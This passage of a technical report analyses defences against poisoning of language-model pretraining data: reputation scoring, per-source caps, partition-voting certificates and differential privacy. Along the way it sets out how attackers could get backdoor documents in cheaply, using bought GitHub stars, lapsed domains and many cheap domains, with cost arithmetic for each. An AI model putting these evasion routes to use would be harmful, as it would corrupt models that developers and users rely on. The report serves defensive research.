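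Filtering repositories by GitHub stars gives little protection, because stars are for sale. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He et al., 2024) searched GitHub's activity records for suspicious patterns and found that fake stars had surged in 2024. Most of them promoted short-lived repositories containing malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats and the like. Dagster, a software company that investigated the market in 2023, found one seller charging $64 for a thousand stars and another charging €0.85 each. At the lower price, an attacker could get 25 repositories past SantaCoder's five-star threshold for $8.

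### Scoring three domains

The signals and weights a builder chooses can determine whether they admit a domain. Suppose a builder is considering three sites, all captured this month. The first is a gardening blog that started six months ago. The second is a village newspaper that has had the same owner for 15 years. The third uses a former magazine's domain, which first appeared in an archive 15 years ago but later lapsed, and which a stranger registered six months ago.

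The builder scores each signal from 0 to 1. The two age scores are the number of years divided by ten, capped at 1. The link scores are invented for the example, and the magazine has the highest because many sites still link to it.

| Signal | New blog | Village newspaper | Former magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since first seen | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Time under present owner | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Trust from links | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

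The final score is a weighted average, and the builder admits domains that reach 0.5.

| Weights | New blog | Village newspaper | Former magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% first seen, 50% links | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 50% present owner, 50% links | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 20% present owner, 80% links | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

With the first set of weights, the stranger's site has the best score of the three. Replacing the first-seen date with the time under the present owner excludes the site, but only if that signal has enough weight. In the last row, the site qualifies again because the links it inherited from the magazine offset its short time under the new owner.

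A better rule is to multiply the link score by the time-under-owner score before averaging. The former magazine's link score then falls from 0.7 to 0.035. Neither of its remaining numbers is above 0.05, so no choice of weights can raise its average past the threshold. The newspaper's score stays the same. Popularity ranks and expert ratings need the same discount if they predate the change of owner.

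A new blog still fails all of these tests. An attacker's new domain would score the same, so the builder cannot use these signals to admit one and reject the other. As with sites on no list, it makes more sense to let new domains supply a few documents than to exclude them.

### Showing the model the source

A builder can also keep a document and label it with its source. The simplest method is to put the web address or domain at the start of each training document. This is meant to help the model learn what kind of content each source tends to publish, and perhaps which sources are reliable.

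In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues added each document's domain to its text for the first 90% of training, without training the model to predict the domain. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work on text without a label. They tested the method on models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test performance of an ordinary model while using 33% less data. Putting "wikipedia.org" before a prompt also made harmful output less likely. The method worked about as well when they replaced the domains with meaningless codes, which suggests that the model benefits from information about which documents belong together.

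Other experiments found narrower benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, while labels for quality or topic gave no clear benefit. The gain from addresses appeared only when the test prompts were fairly long. Higuchi and colleagues (2025) found that prompt length also mattered with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the type of text, and hurt when it was not.

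An earlier experiment gives the best reason to think that labels might weaken the effect of poisoned data. In *Implicit Meta-learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on invented definitions marked with random tags. One tag marked definitions that helped answer later questions, and another marked definitions that did not. When the researchers then trained the models on new definitions, the models made more use of those with the first tag. In principle, a model could learn to discount an unreliable website in the same way.

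None of these four studies trained a model on documents containing a planted backdoor, so it is unknown whether source labels would raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. The labels would probably help least against new domains, because a model can't learn much about a source it has seen only ten times. If an attacker took over a respected site, the poisoned documents there would carry a trusted label, which could even make the model more likely to learn from them.

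## Capping how much one source can supply

New domains get similar reputation scores whether an honest writer or an attacker owns them, so a corpus builder who admits them needs to limit how much each can supply. A per-source cap sets this limit as a maximum number of documents or tokens.

### How to apply a cap

To cap each source at *c* documents, the builder takes these steps:

1. Assign every document to a source, such as a registrable domain or an account.
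2. Count the source's documents, *n*.
3. Keep the smaller of *n* and *c*, so that a source with *c* documents or fewer loses nothing.
4. Choose which documents to keep by hash. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The builder sorts the source's documents by this number and keeps the *c* lowest.
5. Stop earlier if the kept documents reach a separate limit on tokens.

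Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* gives a short query for counting the pages per registered domain in a crawl of 2.19 billion pages. Running such counts over the whole index takes a few minutes and costs a few cents.

Which documents the builder keeps matters a great deal on a forum or blog platform that counts as one source, but hardly at all on an attacker's own domain, where every document may be poisoned. If the builder keeps the newest, longest or best-scoring posts, an attacker can write posts that rank first. Keeping the posts with the lowest hashes isn't safe either if the hash function is publicly known, because an attacker can reword a post until its hash is very low. The builder can prevent this by adding a secret key, chosen only after the crawl, to each text before hashing it. Hashing the text is also better than hashing the address, because then posting one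 text at 50 addresses doesn't give it 50 chances.

The hash stops the attacker from choosing which posts get in, but the attacker can still get more in by writing more of them. Someone who writes 500 of a forum's 2,000 posts will get an average of 2.5 of the ten places.

The token limit matters because a single page can be very long. According to Nagel, Common Crawl truncated pages at 1 MiB in 2023. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 260,000 tokens, as many as in 156 of the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment.

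### Flat, square-root, logarithmic and percentage caps

The cap can be the same for every source or depend on the size of the source or the corpus. Suppose a corpus of 40,000 documents comes from one platform with 10,000, ten large sites with 1,000 each, 100 medium sites with 100 each, and 1,000 small sites with 10 each.

Two numbers describe how concentrated it is. One is the largest source's share, which is 25%. The other is the effective number of sources:

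N = 1 / Σ *p*²

Here *p* is each source's share of the documents, and the sum runs over all sources. If every source supplied the same number of documents, N would equal the number of sources, 1,111. In this corpus N is only 14, mainly because so many of the documents come from the platform.

The last column of the table shows how many new domains an attacker would need to get 250 documents into the corpus if each domain had 1,000 pages and every page passed the filters.

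| Cap | Kept per platform / large / medium / small source | Total kept | Largest share | Effective sources | Attacker's domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 / 1,000 / 100 / 10 | 40,000 | 25% | 14 | 1 |
| Flat, 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 10 | 21,100 | 0.47% | 368 | 3 |
| Flat, 10 | 10 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 11,110 | 0.09% | 1,111 | 25 |
| Square root of *n* | 100 / 32 / 10 / 3 | 4,420 | 2.3% | 498 | 8 |
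| Logarithm of *n* (base 2) | 13 / 10 / 7 / 3 | 3,813 | 0.34% | 965 | 25 |
| 1% of the original corpus | 400 / 400 / 100 / 10 | 24,400 | 1.6% | 208 | 1 |
| 1% of the finished corpus | 224 / 224 / 100 / 10 | 22,464 | 1.0% | 305 | 2 |

The flat caps perform best here. A flat cap of 10 forces the attacker to use as many domains as the logarithmic cap does, but keeps almost three times as much text. The square-root and logarithmic caps waste text by cutting small sites from ten documents to three, although those sites could never dominate the corpus.

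An attacker can also raise the square-root cap by adding pages. With 62,500 pages, a domain could supply 250 documents. Common Crawl's limit of 1,000 pages for an unknown domain prevents this within one crawl, but a builder with their own crawler may have no such limit. Multiplying the square root by ten would spare the small and medium sites, but a new domain with 1,000 pages could then supply 316 documents.

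Percentage caps are easy to get wrong. A limit of 1% of the original corpus leaves the largest source with 1.6% of the final corpus, because the cap also shrinks the total. To hold that source to 1% of the final corpus, the builder has to recalculate the limit until it stops changing, which here happens at 224. A percentage cap also lets each source supply more as the corpus grows.

The effective number of sources measures balance but doesn't measure safety. An attacker who registers a thousand domains and puts ten documents on each will raise it.

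### How concentrated real corpora are

On the web as a whole, even the largest domains supply only a small share of pages. Common Crawl publishes counts for the 500 largest domains in its December 2025 crawl, including these:

| Domain | Pages | Share of the crawl | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 19.4 million | 0.89% | 243,824 |
| wikipedia.org | 4.3 million | 0.20% | 368 |
| wordpress.org | 1.9 million | 0.09% | 215 |
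| weebly.com | 304,000 | 0.01% | 72,113 |
| github.com | 249,000 | 0.01% | 42 |

The ten largest domains together supply 1.6% of the pages. Their shares alone limit the effective number of sources to at most about 11,500, even though the crawl covers tens of millions of domains. Blogspot accounts for more than nine-tenths of the sum of squared shares used to calculate that limit. If the builder counts each blog separately, Blogspot becomes 243,824 sources averaging 79 pages each.

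A cap in the thousands of documents per domain would affect very few domains. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, counted the domains in a cleaned Common Crawl subset of 200 billion tokens. About 18,500 had more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million had fewer, so a cap of 1,000 would leave more than 99.8% of domains untouched.

Finished corpora can be much more concentrated than the crawl. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the most common source in C4, the *New York Times*, supplied less than 0.05% of its pages. In the English part of mC4, a related multilingual corpus, google.com supplied over 5% of the documents. Small specialised datasets can be even more concentrated. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of structured data extraction from web pages, ten domains supply 44.2% of the examples, including 10.9% from Amazon, while more than half of the domains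 supply only one example each.

A source's share of the documents can also be very different from its share of the tokens. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built from 26 crawls of German university websites. Ten domains supplied 36% of the tokens from web pages but only 5% of the documents. A cap on documents could leave most of that imbalance in place, so the builder should measure both shares.

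### Where the cap goes in the pipeline

A per-source cap can let in fewer documents when it is applied before filtering than after. If a share *p* of a source's documents passes the filters, a cap of *c* lets in up to about *c* × *p* documents when applied before filtering, and up to *c* when applied after. Common Crawl's page limits apply before filtering.

The difficulty with capping first is that *p* depends on who is writing. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl through reproductions of three filtering pipelines. They also rebuilt a tarpit and tried its generated text in six page formats. The table shows what a cap of 1,000 pages before filtering would mean at those rates, using the best of the six formats for each pipeline:

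| Pipeline | Ordinary pages that pass | Domains for 250 documents | Tarpit pages that pass | Domains for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 3 | 91.9% | 1 |
| C4 | 15.3% | 2 | 49.2% | 1 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 125 | 4.4% | 6 |

At FineWeb's average pass rate, about 87 documents per domain pass the filters, so an attacker needs three domains. That rate is low partly because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. An attacker who writes well-formatted pages in English could get more than 900 documents from a single domain past the filters.

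Repeated crawls raise the total further. *FineWeb2* draws on almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, so a cap of ten documents per domain per snapshot would still let one domain supply nearly 1,000. An attacker with a single domain could post ten new pages for each monthly crawl and reach 250 in just over two years, for about $30 in registration fees.

The hash makes it easy to apply one cap across all crawls. For each source, the builder stores only the *c* documents with the lowest hash values so far. When a new crawl arrives, the builder adds its documents and again keeps the lowest *c*. If the key stays the same, the result is the same as processing all the crawls together. The builder must therefore keep using the same key, and keep it secret, for as long as the corpus grows.

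Deduplication should also come before the cap. Idahl and colleagues extracted 786 million texts from web pages, but only 111 million were distinct, so each appeared about seven times on average. If the builder counts copies, an honest university can use up its allowance on repeats of one page, while an attacker who writes fresh text for every crawl wastes none of theirs. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes the DCLM corpus, reports that deduplication removes a larger share of the text as the pool grows, so deduplicating one crawl at a time would leave more copies to count against the cap.

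When several sites carry the same text, deduplication also determines which site's cap it counts toward. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained 2-billion-parameter models after keeping either the older copy, the newer one or a random one. Average accuracy was 60.5% with the older copies, 60.0% with random ones and 58.9% with the newer ones. Keeping the older copy may also improve security, because an attacker cannot then displace a popular article by republishing a slightly altered version.

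### What a cap costs the attacker

The following derivation is original arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose an attack needs *m* documents in the finished corpus, the cap after filtering is *c*, and an acceptable source costs *P*. With *k* sources the attacker can place at most *k* × *c* documents, so *k* must be at least *m*/*c*, rounded up. The cost is therefore about

(*m*/*c*) × *P*

If *m* is 250, the number of documents in the gibberish experiment, an attacker facing a cap of 1,000 documents per domain before FineWeb's filters needs three domains at the average pass rate. A cap of ten after filtering raises that to 25. The table shows what these domains would cost at different prices. The last price is an assumption about what an established site might sell for.

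| Price of one source | Cap of 1,000 before filtering | Cap of 10 after filtering | Cap of 1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (new domain) | $30 | $250 | $2,500 |
| $20 (new domain, held for two years) | $60 | $500 | $5,000 |
| $2,000 (established site) | $6,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

At ordinary registration prices, an attacker can evade all three caps cheaply. Even a cap of one document per domain would add only $2,500 to the cost of the attack. A cap forces the attacker to buy more sources, so it helps most when the builder also makes each source expensive, for example by accepting only established sites or accounts with a long history. If free blogs count as separate sources, the price of a source, *P*, is close to zero and so is the cost.

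By the same formula, a builder who wants the attack to cost at least *B* must set the cap no higher than *m* × *P*/*B*. With $10 domains and a target of $10,000, that limit is a quarter of a document per domain, so even a cap of one document is too high. With $2,000 sites and the same target, the cap can be as high as 50.

A low cap also forces an attacker to use more domains, which gives the builder more chances to notice the attack. If checks have a 5% chance of catching each of the attacker's domains, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is 14% with three domains and 72% with 25. Catching one domain only helps much if the builder can use it to find the others, and the attacker will try to make them look unrelated.

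The value of *m* is the least certain part of the calculation. A harder attack that needs more documents costs proportionally more, but a cautious builder should still plan for 250 documents.

### Giving trusted sources a higher cap

A builder may want to take ten documents from an unknown domain and thousands from a respected one. This keeps a lot of good text, but it also lets an attacker choose which source to buy. The following arithmetic is again original to this report. If a source with reputation *r* has price *P*(*r*) and cap *c*(*r*), the attacker looks for the reputation with the lowest price per admitted document, *P*(*r*)/*c*(*r*).

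Suppose the builder sets three caps, and the prices are as follows:

| Source | Price | Cap | Price per document | Cost of placing 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | $10 | 10 | $1.00 | $250 |
| Old domain bought at auction | $100 | 1,000 | $0.10 | $100 |
| Well-known site | $5,000 | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |

The attacker buys the old domain, which costs ten times as much as a new one but can supply a hundred times as many documents. The higher cap makes the attack cheaper than it would be if every domain were capped at ten documents. Lowering the cap on old domains to 100 fixes this, since the attacker would then need to buy three of them for $300.

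The cap should therefore grow no faster than the price of the reputation. If a better reputation costs ten times as much, the cap can be up to ten times as high. By this rule the well-known site's cap should be at most 5,000 documents, although this makes no difference to an attacker who needs only 250 and has to buy the whole site anyway.

Common Crawl's 2022 limits, which can serve as a test, rise from 1,000 pages for an unknown domain to 35 million for the top ones, so a top rank would have to cost 35,000 times as much as a new domain, or $350,000. That seems plausible for the web's most prominent sites, but more doubtful for the middle of the scale. If a domain ranked one millionth gets about 11,000 pages, as estimated earlier, its rank should cost at least $110, and a single well-placed link might cost less.

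Popularity ranks would be an even worse basis for caps. Galloway and colleagues got a domain into Tranco's top million for $10, on top of about $10 for the domain itself. Because such a domain costs only about twice as much as a new one, a builder who used that rank to set caps could safely allow it only twice as much data.

The safe cap for a source depends on the easiest way to publish there, which may be far easier than owning the source. On a newspaper site with an open comments section, it may take only writing a comment. A high cap for the whole site is then unsafe, and the builder has to separate the comments from the articles or apply the cap to each account.

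There is little evidence that a higher cap for well-linked sites improves the model. Ostendorff recounts that DCLM's builders sorted documents into five groups by PageRank and found that no group did better than a random sample. Other reputation signals might still help, but a builder should have a better reason than link rank for taking more from a site.

### Which builders have used caps

Explicit caps are easiest to find in datasets of code, where a few huge projects could otherwise dominate. Their makers chose them for balance:

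| Dataset | Limit per repository |
|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion* (2021) | 1,500 methods (named blocks of code) |
| *Repository-Level Prompt Generation for Large Language Models of Code* (2022) | 10,000 examples, chosen at random |
| *CIDR* (2026) | 1.5 million tokens |

All three limits are too high to stop a small backdoor attack. The *CIDR* cap, for instance, is about 0.5% of a training set of 296 million tokens. That keeps any one project from dominating but leaves room for nearly 900 poisoned documents of the length used in the gibberish experiment.

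*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a harsher rule that drops any repository with more than 2 million tokens. This excludes large legitimate projects entirely, and an attacker can avoid it by keeping the repository below the limit.

The large text collections FineWeb, DCLM, Dolma 3, the Common Pile and HPLT do not appear to have a published cap per domain, and neither does the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss model. No one seems to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without such a cap. Companies that keep their data pipelines secret may use caps. Idahl and colleagues leave the decision to users and give them each document's host and crawl dates so they can correct the imbalance.

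Steps other than a cap can reduce a large source's share. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports that Wikipedia's share of documents generally fell after the builders deduplicated the whole corpus at once. However, they had more reason to limit other sources than Wikipedia.

The closest published experiment balances whole datasets against one another. Parmar and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of English from collections such as books, news and web crawls. They compared hand-chosen weights with UniMax, which weights every collection equally unless this would repeat a small one too often. UniMax raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 67.1%. For code, weighting each programming language by the size of its collection did slightly better than UniMax.

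Wettig and colleagues grouped pages by topic and format rather than by website because there were too many sites to balance. Choosing a better mix of these groups raised a small model's average score from 51.6% to 54.6%. Both studies show that the mix of a corpus affects the model trained on it, but neither shows whether capping each website would help or hurt.

### What a cap costs the builder

Low caps discard most of a web crawl. In the typical crawl that Nagel describes, 3 billion pages came from 35 million domains. A cap of ten pages per domain would keep at most 350 million pages, or about 12%. It would keep ten of Wikipedia's 4.3 million pages in the December 2025 crawl, the same number as from a site that sells phone cases.

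The loss is worse if good pages cluster on certain sites, as some evidence suggests they do. Ostendorff estimated that 62% of the high-quality pages Common Crawl had left behind were on 6.5% of hosts. A flat cap applied after the crawl gives up some of the benefit he found in crawling the best hosts deeply. As the simulated budget grew, that benefit shrank to 1.7 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling all hosts to equal depth. He did not measure the effect on a trained model.

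How much a cap hurts also depends on what the source contains. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a Pashto corpus in which 16,867 documents, mostly digitised books and government reports, make up 0.6% of the total. They contain 2.2 million distinct words found nowhere else in the corpus, or 35% of its vocabulary, although some of these may be scanning errors. If all these documents had come from one national library, a cap of 1,000 documents would have removed 94% of them. For a small language, the builder should check each of the largest sources before capping it.

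Caps also conflict with the common practice of training a model on the most trusted sources several times. If the builder keeps ten documents from each source and includes each one four times, the model trains on 40 per source. If a repeated poisoned document works as well as a new one, an attacker who gets into these sources needs seven sources instead of 25 to reach 250 poisoned documents. A cautious builder would therefore count each repeat towards the cap.

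Repeating text may help little when there is plenty of other text. Parmar and colleagues also varied how often UniMax could repeat a collection. Average accuracy was 67.1% when training used each document at most once, and about 66.5% when the limit was two or four times. They had far more text than they needed, so the result may not hold for a language or specialised subject with little text available.

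The builder can exempt a few large, valuable sources, such as Wikipedia, from the general cap. The builder then takes their text from an official copy instead of the crawl and checks it separately, for example by limiting how much can come from any one editor's account. The list of exemptions has to stay short because the cap does not limit how much text an attacker can add through an exempt source.

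## Turning caps into guarantees by partitioning the corpus

A per-source cap limits how much text an attacker can place, but it doesn't guarantee that this amount is too small to change the model, because a cleverer attack might need fewer than 250 documents. A partition defence can give a proof that covers every attack, including unknown ones. The builder splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A poisoned document that can reach only one part can change only one vote.

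### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the method for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list. It has three steps:

1. **Split.** Hash each training sample and use the result to assign it to one of *k* parts. The hash depends only on the sample itself, so adding or removing one sample never moves another.
2. **Train.** Train one model on each part. Sort the samples and fix the random seed first, so that the same part always produces the same model.
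3. **Vote.** Give a new input to all *k* models and return the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label that comes first in the list wins.

Suppose label *c* wins with *n*(*c*) votes. Theorem 1 of the paper defines

ρ = ⌊(*n*(*c*) − max [*n*(*c*′) + 1 if *c*′ comes before *c* in the list]) / 2⌋

The maximum runs over every other label *c*′, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. Adding or removing up to ρ training samples cannot change the input's winning label. Each input has its own ρ, called its certificate.

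Each added or removed sample changes one part and so affects at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. The proof holds whatever the sample contains, even if a single bad sample completely controls its model. Editing a sample counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another.

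A builder doesn't need to start with a clean corpus. If an attacker has already inserted ρ samples or fewer, the vote is the same as it would have been without them. The vote may still be wrong, because the theorem covers only the effect of changes to the corpus.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many insertions or removals could be made with at least half of the test images still labelled correctly.

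| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |

With *k* models, a certificate can never exceed *k*/2, so large guarantees need many parts, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. Digits are so simple that a vote among models trained on about 20 images each still works well. On the photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse.

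### From samples to sources

A corpus builder would rather know how many hostile sources a model can withstand than how many hostile documents. The derivation below combines Theorem 1 with a per-source cap and is original to this report.

If the builder assigns documents to parts by hashing each one separately and caps every source at *c* documents, a new hostile source can change at most *c* parts. Someone who takes over an existing source can change up to 2*c*, because they can remove up to *c* honest documents and add up to *c* bad ones. If the builder hashes the source's name instead, all its documents go to the same part, and either attacker can change only that one.

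If 700 of 1,000 models vote for the winner, 200 for the runner-up and 100 for other labels, and ties go to the winner, ρ is 250 parts.

| What the builder hashes | New sources withstood | Taken-over sources withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Each document, with a cap of 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Each document, with a cap of 10 | 25 | 12 |
| Each document, with a cap of 1 | 250 | 125 |
| The whole source, with any cap | 250 | 250 |

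When the builder hashes individual documents, lowering the cap directly strengthens the guarantee. Hashing whole sources gives the best guarantee at any cap, and the cap then only helps keep the parts similar in size.

An attacker can still defeat either method with Sybil identities. Exceeding the guarantee in the last row takes 251 domains, which cost $2,510 at $10 each. If the builder counts every free blog as its own source, the attacker pays nothing.

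*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) already hashes whole sources, but its sources are the clients in federated learning rather than websites. Clients are phones or organisations that train a shared model together without handing over their data. The method hashes each client's user ID to assign the client to a group, trains one model per group and takes a vote. Its certificate has the same form as Theorem 1 but counts malicious clients. Cao, Zhang and colleagues point out that guarantees based on samples fail in this setting because one client can poison any number of samples.

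Cao and colleagues divided MNIST evenly among 1,000 clients in 500 groups. Even with 100 malicious clients, the vote was provably correct on 81% of test images. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes an earlier version with randomly chosen groups, which reached 88% with 20 malicious clients. The later study also tested next-word prediction on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, which is closer to a web corpus. On all five of its datasets, the researchers could guarantee nothing for an ordinary single model once one client was malicious.

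### The price of splitting the data

Hashing whole sources makes the parts uneven. With 1,000 parts and no cap, Blogspot's 0.89% of the crawl would make its part about ten times the average size. Uneven parts tend to lower the models' average accuracy, because a model generally loses more from halving its data than it gains from doubling it. In a variant of their method that defends only against changed labels, Levine and Feizi found that models trained on equal parts of MNIST averaged 80.77% accuracy, compared with 78.64% for hashed parts.

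A cap fixes most of the unevenness, but each model still trains on less varied data. Only one model in 1,000 would train on Wikipedia. When Cao and colleagues gave clients less similar sets of digits, the share of images on which the vote was provably correct with 100 malicious clients fell from 81% to 74% at best. A builder could give Wikipedia to every model, but the guarantee would then hold only if nobody had poisoned Wikipedia.

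Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this drawback on a harder task, sorting 1.28 million small photographs into 1,000 classes. When they used *k* models, they divided the width of each model's layers by √*k*. The last column below follows from Theorem 1 and assumes a unanimous vote.

| Models | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Most changes withstood |
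|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 35.92% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 1 |
| 7 | 25.96% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 3 |
| 16 | 18.29% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 8 |

Training took less compute, but accuracy fell sharply. With 16 models, the builder loses about two-thirds of the accuracy in exchange for a guarantee against at most eight changed images.

Wang and Feizi suggest a way to estimate how many parts a dataset can support. The builder trains single models on small fractions of the data to find how much one model needs to reach the target accuracy, then divides the size of the dataset by that amount. If a tenth of the data is enough, the builder can split the dataset into ten parts.

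### Letting the parts overlap

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) obtained slightly larger certificates in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into *k* × *d* small parts and use each part to train *d* of *k* × *d* models. Each model still learns from 1/*k* of the data on average, and a poisoned sample reaches *d* models, the same share of the voters as before.

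The improvement comes from checking how those *d* models vote. Suppose *d* is 4, and of the four models that share a part, two vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for another label. An attacker who controls all four can narrow the gap between the winner and the runner-up by two votes for each model that voted for the winner, one for the model that voted for another label, and none for the model that already voted for the runner-up. The total is five votes, whereas the simpler proof would have to allow for eight.

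At the same number of poisoned samples, this raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct label by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, but the builder has to train and run *d* times as many models. The same argument works if the builder hashes sources, but the gain is small for the extra computation.

### How much more a real attack might need

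A certificate is calculated as if one bad sample were enough to control a model, which is rarely true. Wang and Feizi tested this with a backdoor that made models choose a particular class whenever a black square appeared in the middle of a picture. With a one-pixel square and 1,281 poisoned images, the attack worked 67.36% of the time on one model and 0.35% of the time on a vote among 16, although the guarantee in Theorem 1 covers at most eight poisoned images.

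The benefit disappeared against an easier backdoor, a square 16 pixels wide, when 1,281 images were poisoned. The attack then succeeded about 99% of the time with or without the vote. With 32 poisoned images, voting reduced its success from 70.27% to 22.51%. These results fit the count rule for backdoors, because splitting the corpus leaves the poisoned share of each part about the same but reduces the number of poisoned samples each model is trained on.

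The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for text. If poisoning one model takes 250 documents, an attacker who has to control 251 of 1,000 models needs about 63,000 documents in the right parts. Under a cap of 100 documents per source, that takes at least 628 sources if the builder hashes documents, and 753 if the builder hashes sources, because each of the 251 parts then needs three. A single model trained on everything would take only three sources to poison. This estimate is unproven and assumes that the result of the gibberish experiment holds for every part.

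### What breaks the proof

The proof requires that a source can affect only the parts its documents go to. Cao and colleagues hash user IDs because clients can't change them after registration. A domain name is also fairly safe if the builder takes it from the crawler's record of where it fetched the page. Git author names are unsafe because someone who makes up 300 of them could affect 300 parts.

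Attackers can also exploit the grouping of domains by owner. If an attacker copies an honest site's analytics code onto their own site, the builder may group the two sites together, and the honest site may move to a different part. The builder therefore has to group sites by facts that outsiders can't alter, or count every site that could move as another change.

The more common problem is a step that processes the whole corpus at once, because it lets one source change which documents the builder keeps from other sources.

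| Step | How one source can affect other parts | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates across the corpus | It copies an honest article, and the builder discards the original | Remove duplicates within each part |
| Keeping the best-scoring tenth of documents | Its high-scoring pages raise the threshold, so honest pages elsewhere fail | Set a fixed score in advance |
| Filling a fixed token budget | Its text takes the place of other sources' text | Give each part its own budget |
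| Capping sources at a percentage of the finished corpus | Its text changes the total, and with it everyone's cap | Use a flat cap |
| Building the tokeniser from the corpus | Its text changes how every document is divided into tokens | Build the tokeniser from separate, trusted text |

A flat per-source cap is safe because it depends only on the source's own documents. Even a small dependence on the rest of the corpus matters. For example, Levine and Feizi found that code they were reusing adjusted images with constants calculated from the whole training set, so they recalculated the constants for each part.

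Removing duplicates within each part leaves copies in different parts, which does little harm because no model sees more than one part. A builder who still wants to remove duplicates across the whole corpus can limit how many documents one source can cause to be removed elsewhere. If hashing assigns each whole source to one part and the limit is 20 documents, the builder counts each hostile source as changing 21 parts, its own and 20 others. A guarantee that tolerates 250 changed parts then covers 11 hostile sources.

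The crawl is also a corpus-wide step, because an attacker's links can change the ranks of other sites and so change how many of their pages the crawler fetches. The guarantee therefore covers only what happens to the pages after the crawl.

### Learning from sources that may be hostile

Other researchers have tried to train one model on data from several sources, some of them hostile. Qiao and Valiant showed in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2018) why it helps to know which samples came from the same source. They estimated how often each of several outcomes occurs. If each source supplies *b* samples and a share *h* of the sources are hostile, the best achievable error is roughly *h*/√*b*. With 10% of sources hostile and 100 samples from each, that is about 1%, compared with 10% without knowing which samples belong together. Grouping the samples helps because a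 hostile source that distorts its data too heavily will stand out from the others.

*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends keeping each source's data separate and combining what the model learns from each with a rule that resists outliers. This works when honest sources all supply similar data, but websites don't, and the paper notes that sources differ in most applications, especially language models. The rule could easily treat an honest site in a rare language as an attack.

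In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), Konstantinov and Lampert instead compare each source with a small reference set that the builder trusts. The more a source differs from the reference set, the less weight it gets in training. A setting called λ controls how strict this is, ranging from merging all the sources to putting all the weight on the one closest to the reference set.

For a web corpus, this is another kind of reputation score. It can miss poisoned text that looks ordinary apart from a rare trigger, because that text will closely match a reference set that doesn't contain the trigger. It is also hard to judge a site from ten pages.

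### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of data can affect a model. Its purpose is to stop the model from revealing what it was trained on, but the same limit applies to poison. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one unit of data. For every set of possible outcomes *S*, the training method *M* must satisfy

P[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

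Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. In practice, developers limit how much each unit can change the model in one training step and then add random noise.

The protection against poisoning depends on the unit that the guarantee covers. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, on the same data mix as the Gemma 2 models. According to Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page, ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit is a sequence, the stretch of tokens that the model processes at once during training. A long document can fill several sequences, and a website can fill thousands.

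Suppose training on clean data would produce some bad behaviour with a probability of one in a million. With one poisoned sequence, the probability is still at most about 7 in a million. The simplest bound for several sequences multiplies by e² for each:

| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
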